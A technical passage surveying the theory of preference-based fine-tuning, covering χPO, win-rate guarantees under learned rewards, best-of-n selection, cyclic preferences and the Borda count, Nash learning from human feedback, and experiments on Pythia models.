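Any improvement over the reference on the learned objective therefore limits how much true reward the policy can lose. In the example, ε is 0.01, so the loss is below 0.0005. If the score is a learned calibrated reward, the true win rate is above 0.5 − ε²/(2β) by the same steps. An error of 0.1 with β = 0.25 guarantees a win rate of at least 0.48. No similar limit exists for reverse KL, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large chi-squared divergence.

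### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a training method with two versions. One fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty. The other, χPO, changes one line of DPO.

DPO works because the KL optimum's density ratios reveal the differences in reward between responses. Under a pure chi-squared penalty this fails for responses that the optimum never gives, since a ratio of zero shows only that the score was too low. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with the same β, which keeps every ratio above zero. The combined function is f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w, and its slope is

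φ(w) = w + log w.

The χPO loss is the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm:

L(π) = − E[ log σ( βφ(w(y_w)) − βφ(w(y_l)) ) ].

They also clip the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward and rewards start at zero.

The logarithm dominates φ at small ratios, where χPO behaves like DPO, and the linear term dominates at large ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and a response should have an implicit reward 5 higher than one whose density ratio is 1. DPO needs a ratio of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, while χPO needs a ratio of about 47.

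The density ratio w of the χPO optimum is at most 1 + R/β for every response. At least one response must have w ≤ 1, and therefore φ(w) ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ(w) is at most 1 + R/β for every other response. When w exceeds 1, it is smaller than φ(w), so the same bound holds for w. The corresponding bound for DPO's optimum is e^(R/β).

This caution lowers the win rate when the rewards are right. In the running example with β = 1, the optimum under both penalties is (0.226, 0.471, 0.303). It wins 55.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.6% under the KL penalty alone.

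### What χPO guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. For a comparison policy π°, let

K(π°) = E[ π°(y|x)/ref(y|x) ] = 1 + 2χ²(π° ‖ ref), with y drawn from π°.

With a suitable β, and up to a constant factor, χPO's expected true reward falls short of π°'s by at most

V · e^(2R) · √( K(π°) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of policies the model can represent, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and V a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. In the running example, K is 3.16 for the RLHF optimum at β = 1 and 10 for the policy that always answers a. Matching that policy to a given accuracy therefore takes about three times as many comparisons as matching the RLHF optimum. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if the policy worth matching is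 well covered.

The proof balances two errors. A large β makes the method too cautious, which adds an error of about β · K(π°), and a small β lets it exploit mistakes in the implicit reward, which adds an error proportional to 1/β. The best β depends on K(π°), which the developer doesn't know. With a default β, the error bound depends on K instead of √K.

The formula is more useful for showing how the result depends on each term than for calculating actual numbers, because the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that pairs are drawn from the reference policy, that the policy class contains the optimum, and that the limit V holds for every policy in that class.

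The theorem depends heavily on the limit V. The policy described earlier reached nearly the minimum DPO loss while giving a one-in-a-million response 90% of the time. If that response never appears in the data, the policy's χPO loss is close to the minimum too. The theorem excludes this policy because its implicit rewards differ by hundreds of thousands, which exceeds V. So a lower χPO loss, like a lower DPO loss, doesn't by itself guarantee a higher win rate.

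### A lower bound for KL methods

Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which KL-based training does badly for every β. The case centres on a prompt with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which.

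For n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With β = 0.1, that mistake has these consequences:

| Policy | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Expected true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.500 |
| DPO's optimum for the wrong reward | 0.401 | 0.596 | 0.201 | 0.487 |
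| χPO's optimum for the wrong reward | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.467 | 0.552 |
| Always the safe response | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.560 |

DPO makes the safe response less likely, although it is the best response in the data, while χPO makes it much more likely.

Raising β to 0.2 would largely fix DPO's problem here, giving an expected reward of 0.416. The full construction therefore adds a second prompt, on which a large β stops the policy from using a small but real difference in reward. Whatever β the developer chooses, DPO then falls short of the safe policy by at least a constant times 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. The same holds for DPO with an added fine-tuning term. χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. Halving it takes four times as much data, while halving 1/log n takes a million comparisons if the developer starts with a thousand.

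This is a worst case, in which the learner can choose only between two reward functions and breaks the tie badly. A learner that could average the two would avoid the problem by giving the rare responses the same reward as the safe one. The published guarantees for DPO with a fine-tuning term assume a reward class that permits such averages, but Huang and colleagues object that neural networks don't form such a class.

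They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a Pythia model of one billion parameters, three runs per setting and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that bad settings harm it much less. Some of this robustness is built in, since χPO applies two penalties at each β where DPO applies one, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. But a tenfold cut in β ruined DPO's performance and lowered χPO's by only a few points.

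### From a learned win rate to a true one

Developers often estimate a win rate with the same learned reward they used to select or train the policy. Sriraman and Block bound how misleading this estimate can be when the response with the higher reward counts as a full win.

Their measure of the reward model's quality is its pairwise error, ε. Draw two responses from the reference and compare the true and learned rankings. The error is 1 if the rankings are opposite, ½ if only one of them is a tie and 0 if they agree, and ε is the average. Stretching the reward scale doesn't affect it. For any policy π and any number M of at least 1,

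| W_true(π) − W_learned(π) | ≤ M · ε + E[ max(w(y) − M, 0) ], with y drawn from the reference.

The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an average over the reference, with each response weighted by w(y). It then splits w into the part up to M and the excess. The first part contributes at most M times the average error under the reference. The excess contributes at most its own average under the reference, since no single error exceeds 1. The argument also works for Bradley-Terry win rates if ε is the average absolute error in the preference probabilities.

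Best-of-4 makes no response more than four times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the second term is zero when M = 4. If ε = 0.05, the true and learned win rates differ by at most 0.20, so a learned win rate of 0.80 guarantees a true win rate of at least 0.60.

A smaller M sometimes gives a slightly better result. For best-of-n without ties, the best choice reduces the bound to 1 − (1 − ε)^n:

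| n | Learned win rate | Guaranteed with M = n | Guaranteed with the best M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.489 | 0.552 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.141 | 0.381 |

The learned win rate keeps rising with n, but the guaranteed win rate peaks at n = 4. The true win rate need not fall after that, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the errors are exactly where selection does the most damage.

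An error of 0.05 is also optimistic. The large reward model that judged the calibrated-reward experiments matched human labels about 77% of the time. If every mismatch were the model's mistake, ε would be 0.23, and the bound for best-of-2 would guarantee a win rate of only 0.26. Some mismatches reflect disagreement among people, but separating those from the model's mistakes would require several human labels for each pair.

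### Is best-of-n optimal with a flawed reward?

Sriraman and Block use the bound to compare best-of-n with any other policy π°. Up to a constant factor, its true win rate falls short of π°'s by at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + E[ max(w°(y) − m, 0) ], with m = n / log(1/ε),

where w° is the density ratio of π°. The first term measures reward hacking and grows with n. The second measures how much of π° best-of-n can't reproduce with so few samples, and it shrinks as n grows.

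They also prove that for every method that works from reference samples and learned rewards, there is some case in which the shortfall is at least of order M · ε + E[ max(w° − M, 0) ] for the best M. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in the worst case. Even with a perfect reward model, matching a policy whose density ratios reach M can take about M samples, so best-of-n doesn't waste samples either.

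Block, Huang and others had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, assuming a small squared error in the reward. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error guarantees little about expected reward, because correctly ordered rewards can still be wrong in size by any amount. Which conclusion about best-of-n applies depends on whether strength of preference should count.

The best n depends on ε, and choosing too large an n still causes reward hacking. Sriraman and Block remove this danger with a small change, in which the developer draws N responses, keeps the best N/M of them and selects one at random. With M fixed, drawing more samples makes the cut-off more precise without making the selection stricter.

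This rule approximates the optimum for another f-divergence, with f(w) = max(w − M, 0). That penalty is zero for density ratios up to M and, with a heavy enough weight, outweighs any gain in win rate from larger ones. With M = 4 and N = 40, the rule picks one of the top ten responses, for a learned win rate of 0.866. Because its density ratios never exceed 4, the true win rate is at least 0.666 when the preference model's error is 0.05, compared with 0.615 for best-of-4. However, its KL divergence from the reference is larger, about 1.1 against 0.64. The ranking of selection rules therefore depends on whether the developer limits the average log ratio or the largest ratio.

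They also prove that a chi-squared version of best-of-n, which the earlier analysis had recommended, can have a win-rate shortfall arbitrarily many times larger than this rule's, even with the best β. The chi-squared version depends on the sizes of the learned rewards, which can be badly wrong even when their order is nearly right.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n limits the damage in a different way, by sometimes returning a response with a lower learned reward. Suppose that 10% of the reference's responses have a flaw that the reward model overrates. These responses have a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 0.5, while for all other responses both rewards are 0. Best-of-8 returns a flawed response whenever it draws one, which happens 57% of the time, and its Bradley-Terry win rate is 0.32. Soft best-of-n with β = 1 returns a flawed response less than 16% of the time, however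 many responses it draws, and its win rate stays above 0.47.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this effect for general rewards. They bound the gap in expected true reward between soft best-of-n and the policy that maximises the true reward, assuming that rewards are bounded and that the learned reward reaches its maximum on some response. Their measure of reward error has a parameter that moves it from the mean squared error towards the largest squared error on any response.

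They identify conditions under which the soft version has a smaller upper bound on loss than ordinary best-of-n, and conclude from theory and experiments that smoothing helps most when the learned reward is poor. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller, so the conclusion depends partly on the experiments. With an accurate reward, smoothing can lower the win rate, as it did in the running example when n was large.

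### Correcting the reward during training

All these methods limit the harm from the reward model's errors without correcting them. Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to keep correcting the reward model. Wu and colleagues analyse this approach for general f-divergences with two algorithms.

The first adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose reward is still uncertain after earlier comparisons, so that the policy tries them. The total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore doubles the bound on the total but makes the bound on the average per round 500 times smaller.

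Calculating that bonus takes a lot of computation, so the second algorithm concentrates its comparisons where an error in the reward would change the policy most. After many rounds, its shortfall is of order 1/T.

The penalty affects these bounds by determining how sensitive the density ratio w is to the estimated reward. If the estimated reward of a response changes slightly, with λ fixed, log w changes by 1/(β · w · f″(w)) times as much, where f″ is the second derivative of f. Apart from the factor 1/β, this sensitivity is 1 for reverse KL at every ratio, w for forward KL, and 1/(1 + 2w) for the mixture of KL and chi-squared that Wu and colleagues use. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely, a small error in its reward therefore changes log w ten times as much under forward KL as under reverse KL, and about a twentieth as much under the mixture as under reverse KL.

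These results assume Bradley-Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1, a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. They also require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, which excludes the pure chi-squared divergence.

The shortfall in these theorems is how far the penalised objective falls below its optimum under the same penalty. A smaller shortfall under the mixture than under reverse KL means that training gets closer to its optimum, but the two optima differ and either could have the higher win rate. The same caution applies to the experiments, which used ten fixed responses with linear rewards and no language model. In them, the mixture had smaller shortfalls than reverse KL, and the second algorithm did better than the first. Sampling from the current policy with no special exploration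 was also competitive, probably because a penalised optimum is random enough to keep trying different responses.

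## Does beating the reference mean beating other opponents?

A policy can beat its reference and still lose to a third policy that the reference beats. Most of the guarantees so far cover only win rate against the reference, and many assume the Bradley-Terry model. Without that assumption, preferences can be cyclic, and win rate against one opponent may be a poor predictor of win rate against others.

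### Preferences that form a cycle

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people who rank three colours. With the colours renamed as rock, paper and scissors, the rankings are:

- Ana: rock, scissors, paper
- Bob: paper, rock, scissors
- Carla: scissors, paper, rock

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer rock to scissors, two prefer scissors to paper, and two prefer paper to rock. If one of them is chosen at random to judge each comparison, the majority's choice wins with probability 2/3.

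Suppose the reference gives rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A policy that always answers rock has a win rate of

0.1 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.617.

A policy that always answers paper wins only 0.383 of its comparisons with the reference, but it beats the rock policy with probability 0.667.

Bradley-Terry rules out such a cycle among single responses, because each winner would need a higher reward than the response it beats, and rewards can't keep rising around a cycle. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit gives rock, paper and scissors the same reward. It then predicts a win probability of 0.5 for every pair, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) points out, and is wrong about all three.

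Policies that mix several responses can form a cycle even under Bradley-Terry. Suppose policy A earns rewards of 20, 40 and 90 equally often, B earns 10, 60 and 80, and C earns 30, 50 and 70. With gaps this large, the higher reward nearly always wins, so across the nine possible pairs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability about 5/9. But under Bradley-Terry, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response still wins at least half the time against every opponent.

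It isn't clear how common cycles are in real preference data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. This result can't hold for every population, since annotators who share a ranking never produce a cycle. And a cycle among poor responses is harmless if some other response beats them all.

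### Averaging log-odds without Bradley-Terry

Under the Bradley-Terry model, expected reward equals the average log-odds of winning, up to a constant. If preferences don't follow that model, maximising average log-odds can produce a policy that loses to the reference.

Suppose the reference answers u 90% of the time, v 10% of the time and y almost never. People are indifferent between u and v, but y beats u with probability 0.44 and v with probability 0.9999. The average log-odds of y are

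0.9 × (−0.241) + 0.1 × 9.210 = 0.70,

while those of u and v are zero. The policy with the highest average log-odds therefore always answers y, and its win rate is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.9999 = 0.496.

The same two probabilities for y are possible under Bradley-Terry, but only if u's reward exceeds v's by 9.45. The average log-odds for u would then be 0.945, and the maximum would be at u, which wins 55% of its comparisons.

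However, RLHF fits one reward to each response rather than calculating log-odds for each pair. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fitted reward behaves differently from those log-odds.

### What a fitted reward model learns

Let μ be the distribution that supplied the training pairs, with both responses drawn from it independently. When the fitted rewards r make the recorded labels as probable as possible, a small change in any one reward has no first-order effect, which means that for every response y

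Σ μ(z) · [ P(y beats z) − σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = 0, summed over responses z.

Moving the second term to the other side gives

average of P(y beats z) = average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ), with z drawn from μ.

The fit can therefore be wrong about every pair and still get each response's average win probability against μ exactly right. Because the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when its average win probability against μ is higher.

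The derivation assumes unlimited data, finite rewards, and a reward model that can set each response's reward separately. It doesn't assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for pairs sampled uniformly, with a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite.

If μ is the reference, a response's average win probability is its calibrated reward C. The KL optimum's density ratio increases with r, and therefore with C. The earlier covariance proof relied only on this relationship, so the RLHF optimum wins at least half its comparisons with the reference even when preferences are cyclic. In the example with u, v and y, y has the lowest fitted reward of the three.

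This guarantee disappears if the pairs come from another model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the pairs come from a model that answers rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. Paper does best against that model, so the fitted reward for paper is 0.48 higher than for rock, and the reward for rock is 0.48 higher than for scissors. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum answers paper 99% of the time and wins 38.5% of its comparisons with the reference. If the pairs had come from the reference, the optimum would have answered rock 94% of the time and won 60.9%.

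Munos and colleagues give this dependence as a reason to train a preference model, which takes both responses as input and estimates P(y beats z) directly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimate doesn't depend on which policy produced the responses. Developers who collect data in several rounds could then keep improving one preference model, whereas a reward model goes out of date when the policy changes. With limited data, a preference model will still be more accurate for the kinds of pairs that are common in its training data.

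### The Borda count

Voting theorists call the average win probability the Borda count. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, so a candidate's total is the number of head-to-head votes the candidate wins.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to this rule with a second example. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters put blue first. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

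Suppose the reference gives each colour a third of the time. Red's win rate against it is 0.633 and blue's is 0.567, but blue beats red with probability 0.6. Red is still the right choice for a developer who wants the highest win rate against this reference. The objection to the Borda count therefore also applies to judging models by their win rate against a fixed reference.

The result also depends on an option that nobody would choose. If voters never saw green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Red's win rate against the reference exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1, where g is the reference's probability of green, so red has the higher win rate only if the reference gives green more than 20% of the time. A developer who removed poor responses from the reference could change which good response has the highest win rate.

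A defender of the Borda count can reply that two of the five voters put blue last, while nobody puts red last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says the rule favours consensus candidates, although it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility if the differences between people act like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

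They also note that voters can gain by misreporting. If the first two voters honestly ranked blue second, blue would beat red by 8 points to 7. By ranking green second instead, they each take a point from blue, so red wins.

Pooling can also combine different criteria. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time.

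*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, however, cites Xiao and colleagues (2025) for a proof that RLHF does choose the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That proof can't cover the case where many people judge the same pair, one person at a time. In that case, the pooled frequencies for the five voters are 0.6, 0.6 and 1, and the fit still puts red first if the pairs are equally common.

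### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the fixed reference with an opponent that can be any policy. They look for the policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is a game in which one player chooses π, the other chooses π′, and their win rates add up to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. The highest win rate the first player can guarantee, v, equals the lowest the second player can hold the first to, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Both players have the same choices, so v is also the highest win rate the second can guarantee, which means the lowest it can hold the first to is 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 0.5. At equilibrium, both players can use the same policy, which wins at least half the time against every opponent, including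 the reference.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that if there is a strict Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives that response. Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it because of how it handles majorities, cycles and irrelevant options.

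Another argument for the equilibrium is its stability. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of people of nearly equal size, whose pooled preferences among three responses form a cycle. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the first response if one group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives the second if that group is slightly larger. When the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time, and small changes in the groups' sizes change these figures only slightly.

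But an equilibrium policy guarantees only a win rate of 0.5. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the equal mixture wins half its comparisons against the reference, while always answering rock wins 0.617 of them. A developer who only needs to improve on the current model would lose that gain by choosing the equilibrium policy to protect against opponents that may never appear.

A mixture also doesn't give each person the answer they prefer, since Ana is as likely to get paper as rock. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always picks it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more responses from the Nash policy isn't enough for what it calls universal alignment. The five-voter example suggests why, since every sample is blue and the two voters who want red never see it.

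Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries, with the large model PaLM 2 as the judge. They trained one policy solely to beat the supervised starting model, and another, Nash-MD, against a mixture of itself and the starting model. The table shows Nash-MD's best-performing setting.

| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to beat the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
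| RLHF | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Nash-MD | 98.2% | 59.8% |

The RLHF policy beat the starting model 94.3% of the time but lost badly to Nash-MD, whose win rate against the starting model was 0.8 points lower. That gap may be noise, and the results don't establish a cycle. They do show that win rates against a weak opponent stop distinguishing good policies once all of them beat it nearly every time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the RLHF policy used a reward model and the others used a preference model.

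### What equilibrium guarantees with a KL penalty

In practice, Nash learning also penalises distance from the reference, since preference models, like reward models, are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes. Each player pays for its own divergence, so the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ ref).

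*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives the game a single equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy, π*. Their penalties then cancel and the payoff is 0.5. No opponent can push it lower, so for every π′

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 0.5 + β · [ KL(π* ‖ ref) − KL(π′ ‖ ref) ].

The reference has zero divergence from itself, so π* beats it by a margin of at least β times the divergence of π* from the reference. π* also wins at least half the time against any policy whose divergence from the reference is no greater than that of π*. A policy with greater divergence can beat π*, but by a margin of at most β times the difference in their divergences. These results don't require the Bradley-Terry assumption.

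In the rock-paper-scissors example with β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.300, 0.067 and 0.633, at a divergence of 0.154:

| Policy | Against the reference | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
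| Equilibrium with β = 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.406 | 0.556 | 0.539 |

The penalised equilibrium loses to the policy that always answers rock, which the guarantee allows because that policy's divergence is 2.303.

### Measuring progress in a game

A developer can't measure progress in Nash learning by the win rate against the current opponent. If a policy plays against a copy of itself, that win rate is always 0.5. If each new policy is the best response to the last one, training can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy then beats its predecessor with probability 0.667, but the win rate against the reference goes from 0.617 to 0.383 to 0.500 and back to 0.617.

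Theorists instead measure how much the best opponent could gain. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy's suboptimality against a given opponent as 0.5 minus the policy's penalised payoff. The largest value over all opponents is the gap, which is zero only at an equilibrium. Rearranging the definition gives

P(π beats ref) ≥ 0.5 + β · KL(π ‖ ref) − gap(π).

A small gap therefore limits how badly a policy can do against the reference, but a smaller gap doesn't mean a higher win rate against it. Without a penalty, the policy (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) has a gap of 0.067, a win rate of 0.535 and a divergence of 0.32. Moving to the equal mixture reduces the gap to zero, but the win rate falls to 0.500 and the divergence rises to 0.51. Regularised correspondence with the reference win rate fails, even though the game uses win rates throughout, because progress in the game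 means doing better against whichever opponent beats the policy most often.

The same thing can happen with a penalty. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium wins slightly less often against the reference than the policy (0.278, 0.027, 0.695) does, and it is slightly further from the reference.

Older methods for solving games often cycle like this, and only the average of all their past policies approaches the equilibrium. Storing many language models to average them would take a lot of storage space, so Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to make the latest policy itself converge. At each step, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, which pulls training back towards the reference. After T steps with a suitable learning rate, the divergence of the equilibrium from the latest policy is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, this bound and Pinsker's inequality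 guarantee a win rate within 0.1 of the equilibrium's after about 40,000 steps.

The proof assumes that preference probabilities are known exactly and that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that most such analyses treat preferences as known, but developers have to learn them through costly comparisons.

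### Other games and repeated best-of-n

Zhang and Ranganath extend the game to h-win rates and see no reason why h must leave probabilities unchanged. But the guarantee of a 0.5 win rate depends on the choice of h. With h = log, the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the minimax argument doesn't apply.

Using log-odds as the payoff keeps the game symmetric and constant-sum, but the equilibrium policy then breaks even in average log-odds and can still lose most comparisons. Suppose rock beats scissors with probability 0.9999, while scissors beats paper and paper beats rock with probability 0.6. The log-odds equilibrium plays paper 92% of the time and wins only 42.8% of comparisons against a policy that always plays scissors.

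In repeated best-of-n, a common procedure, a developer trains a policy to imitate its own best-of-n output, then repeats the process with the resulting policy. Yang and colleagues prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the logarithmic game, in which each player maximises the average of log F(y), where F(y) is the chance that the player's response y scores at least as well as a response from the opponent.

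The reason is visible in the density ratio of best-of-n, which for continuous rewards is n · F(y)^(n−1). Each round adds (n − 1) · log F(y) to a response's log-probability, apart from a constant. Without any pull towards the reference, T rounds amount to best-of-n^T, so five rounds of best-of-4 match a single best-of-1,024, and the policy ends up always giving a response with the highest reward. If the developer mixes the reference back in at suitable rates after each round, the process settles where

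π(y) ∝ ref(y) · F(y)^(1/β),

which is the best response to itself in the logarithmic game with a KL penalty of weight β.

Yang and colleagues prefer the ordinary win-rate game because it is easier to solve, and their method, WIND (for win rate dominance), finds that game's equilibrium. They prove that the two games have nearly the same solution when β is small enough. The threshold depends on how often the reference gives the best response. In the earlier three-response example, where that probability is 0.1, the theorem applies only for β below about 0.0155. At β = 0.005, the differences between the two policies' probabilities add up to at most 0.054.

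Their preferences come from a reward, and the higher reward always wins, so their setting has no cycles. The link between the two games therefore doesn't show that repeated best-of-n can handle rock-paper-scissors preferences.

### Average utility and distortion

Even a policy that wins half its comparisons with every opponent may serve people poorly, because the comparisons don't measure how much each person gains. In May 2025, Gölz and colleagues measured this loss by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

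Their beta is a Bradley-Terry parameter, the sharpness of users' choices in their model, and not the weight of the KL penalty. Written as s, it gives these bounds for large s and unlimited data:

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on divergence | about s/2 | between about s and s²/4 |
| Limit on divergence, pairs drawn independently | about s/2 | can grow exponentially with s |
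| Pairs drawn in a correlated way | about s/2 | no limit for any s |

Nash learning therefore matches the limit given earlier on what any method can guarantee with one comparison per user. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the exact bound for Nash learning is 2.34.

In Nash learning, the equilibrium within a divergence limit wins at least half its comparisons with every policy inside that limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Over the range from −s to s, the logistic curve is close enough to a straight line that a policy can't win half its comparisons with that one if its own average utility is much lower. This proof works for any way of sampling pairs and for other distance limits, such as one on the chi-squared divergence.

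RLHF does badly when the training pairs come from a different distribution than the reference. In an example of Gölz and colleagues' construction with s = 5, a majority of 97% gets utility 0.2 from a, 0 from b and 1 from c, while a minority of 3% gets 1 from b and 0 from the others. Average utility is 0.194 for a and only 0.03 for b, and a beats b 71% of the time. But b beats c 3.6% of the time, while a beats c 3.2% of the time, so the fit gives b a higher reward than a if 99% of the responses in the data are c.

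Suppose the reference almost never answers c and splits its answers evenly between a and b. A limit of log 2 on the divergence lets the policy move freely between a and b but not to c, so RLHF chooses b almost every time. Users get less than a sixth of the utility they could have had, and the policy wins only about 40% of its comparisons with the reference. People prefer c to a and a to b, so this happens without a cycle in their preferences.

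Gölz and colleagues don't know how large RLHF's distortion can be when the pairs do come from the reference and the divergence is limited. They prove only that it can't be lower than it is without the limit.

The same problem affects public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from users with very different needs, so a chatbot's position depends partly on which opponents it is compared with. Gölz and colleagues worry that the site pairs new and highly ranked models more often than others.

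They also warn that high average utility is "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. If a response gives 90% of users a utility of 0.6 and the other 10% nothing, its average is 0.54. A method with no distortion would choose it over a response that gives everyone 0.5.

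## Do training runs follow the theory?

Training runs only partly follow the theory. In the most direct test, fine-tuning on preferred responses came close to its predicted win rate, while RLHF, which has a stronger guarantee, fell well short of its own. The guarantees apply to a policy that has a better objective value, but they don't ensure that training finds one.

### The Pythia experiments

Zhang and Ranganath ran this test on Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt, and HH, the Anthropic dataset introduced earlier as HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned the model on all the responses in a dataset, good and bad, and used the result as both the starting model and the anchor.

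To make the training labels consistent with the final judge, they trained another Pythia model to pick the better of two responses and treated its probabilities as the true preferences. This "oracle" relabelled the training pairs and later scored each trained policy on 100 test prompts per dataset. Its choices matched the original labels 68.8% of the time. They made its preferences more extreme by multiplying its log-odds by five, which turns a preference of 0.60 into one of 0.88.

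They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise h-win rate minus a KL penalty. They tried three choices of h: the identity (which gives the ordinary win rate), the logarithm and the log-odds. They combined these with four values of β and three sources of preference probabilities, which gave 36 settings per dataset. The sources were the oracle itself, a Bradley-Terry reward model, and a learned preference model that takes both responses as input together. The two learned models agreed with the oracle on 80% to 85% of pairs. RLHF is the combination of log-odds with the reward model.

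### Expected and observed win rates

One can predict the win rate of an objective's optimum without training a model, by sampling responses from the starting model and averaging their calibrated rewards, weighted by the optimum's density ratios. For fine-tuning, this gives the win rate in Theorem 5.1. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, so their predicted win rates are the same.

On OpenAssistant, fine-tuning performed as predicted, and so did DPO with a strong penalty. RLHF did much worse than predicted, as did DPO with a weak penalty. To test whether an imperfect reward model explained RLHF's result, Zhang and Ranganath replaced the reward model with the oracle, but the win rates fell further. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of comparisons won against the starting model.

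| Data | Source of preferences | h | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
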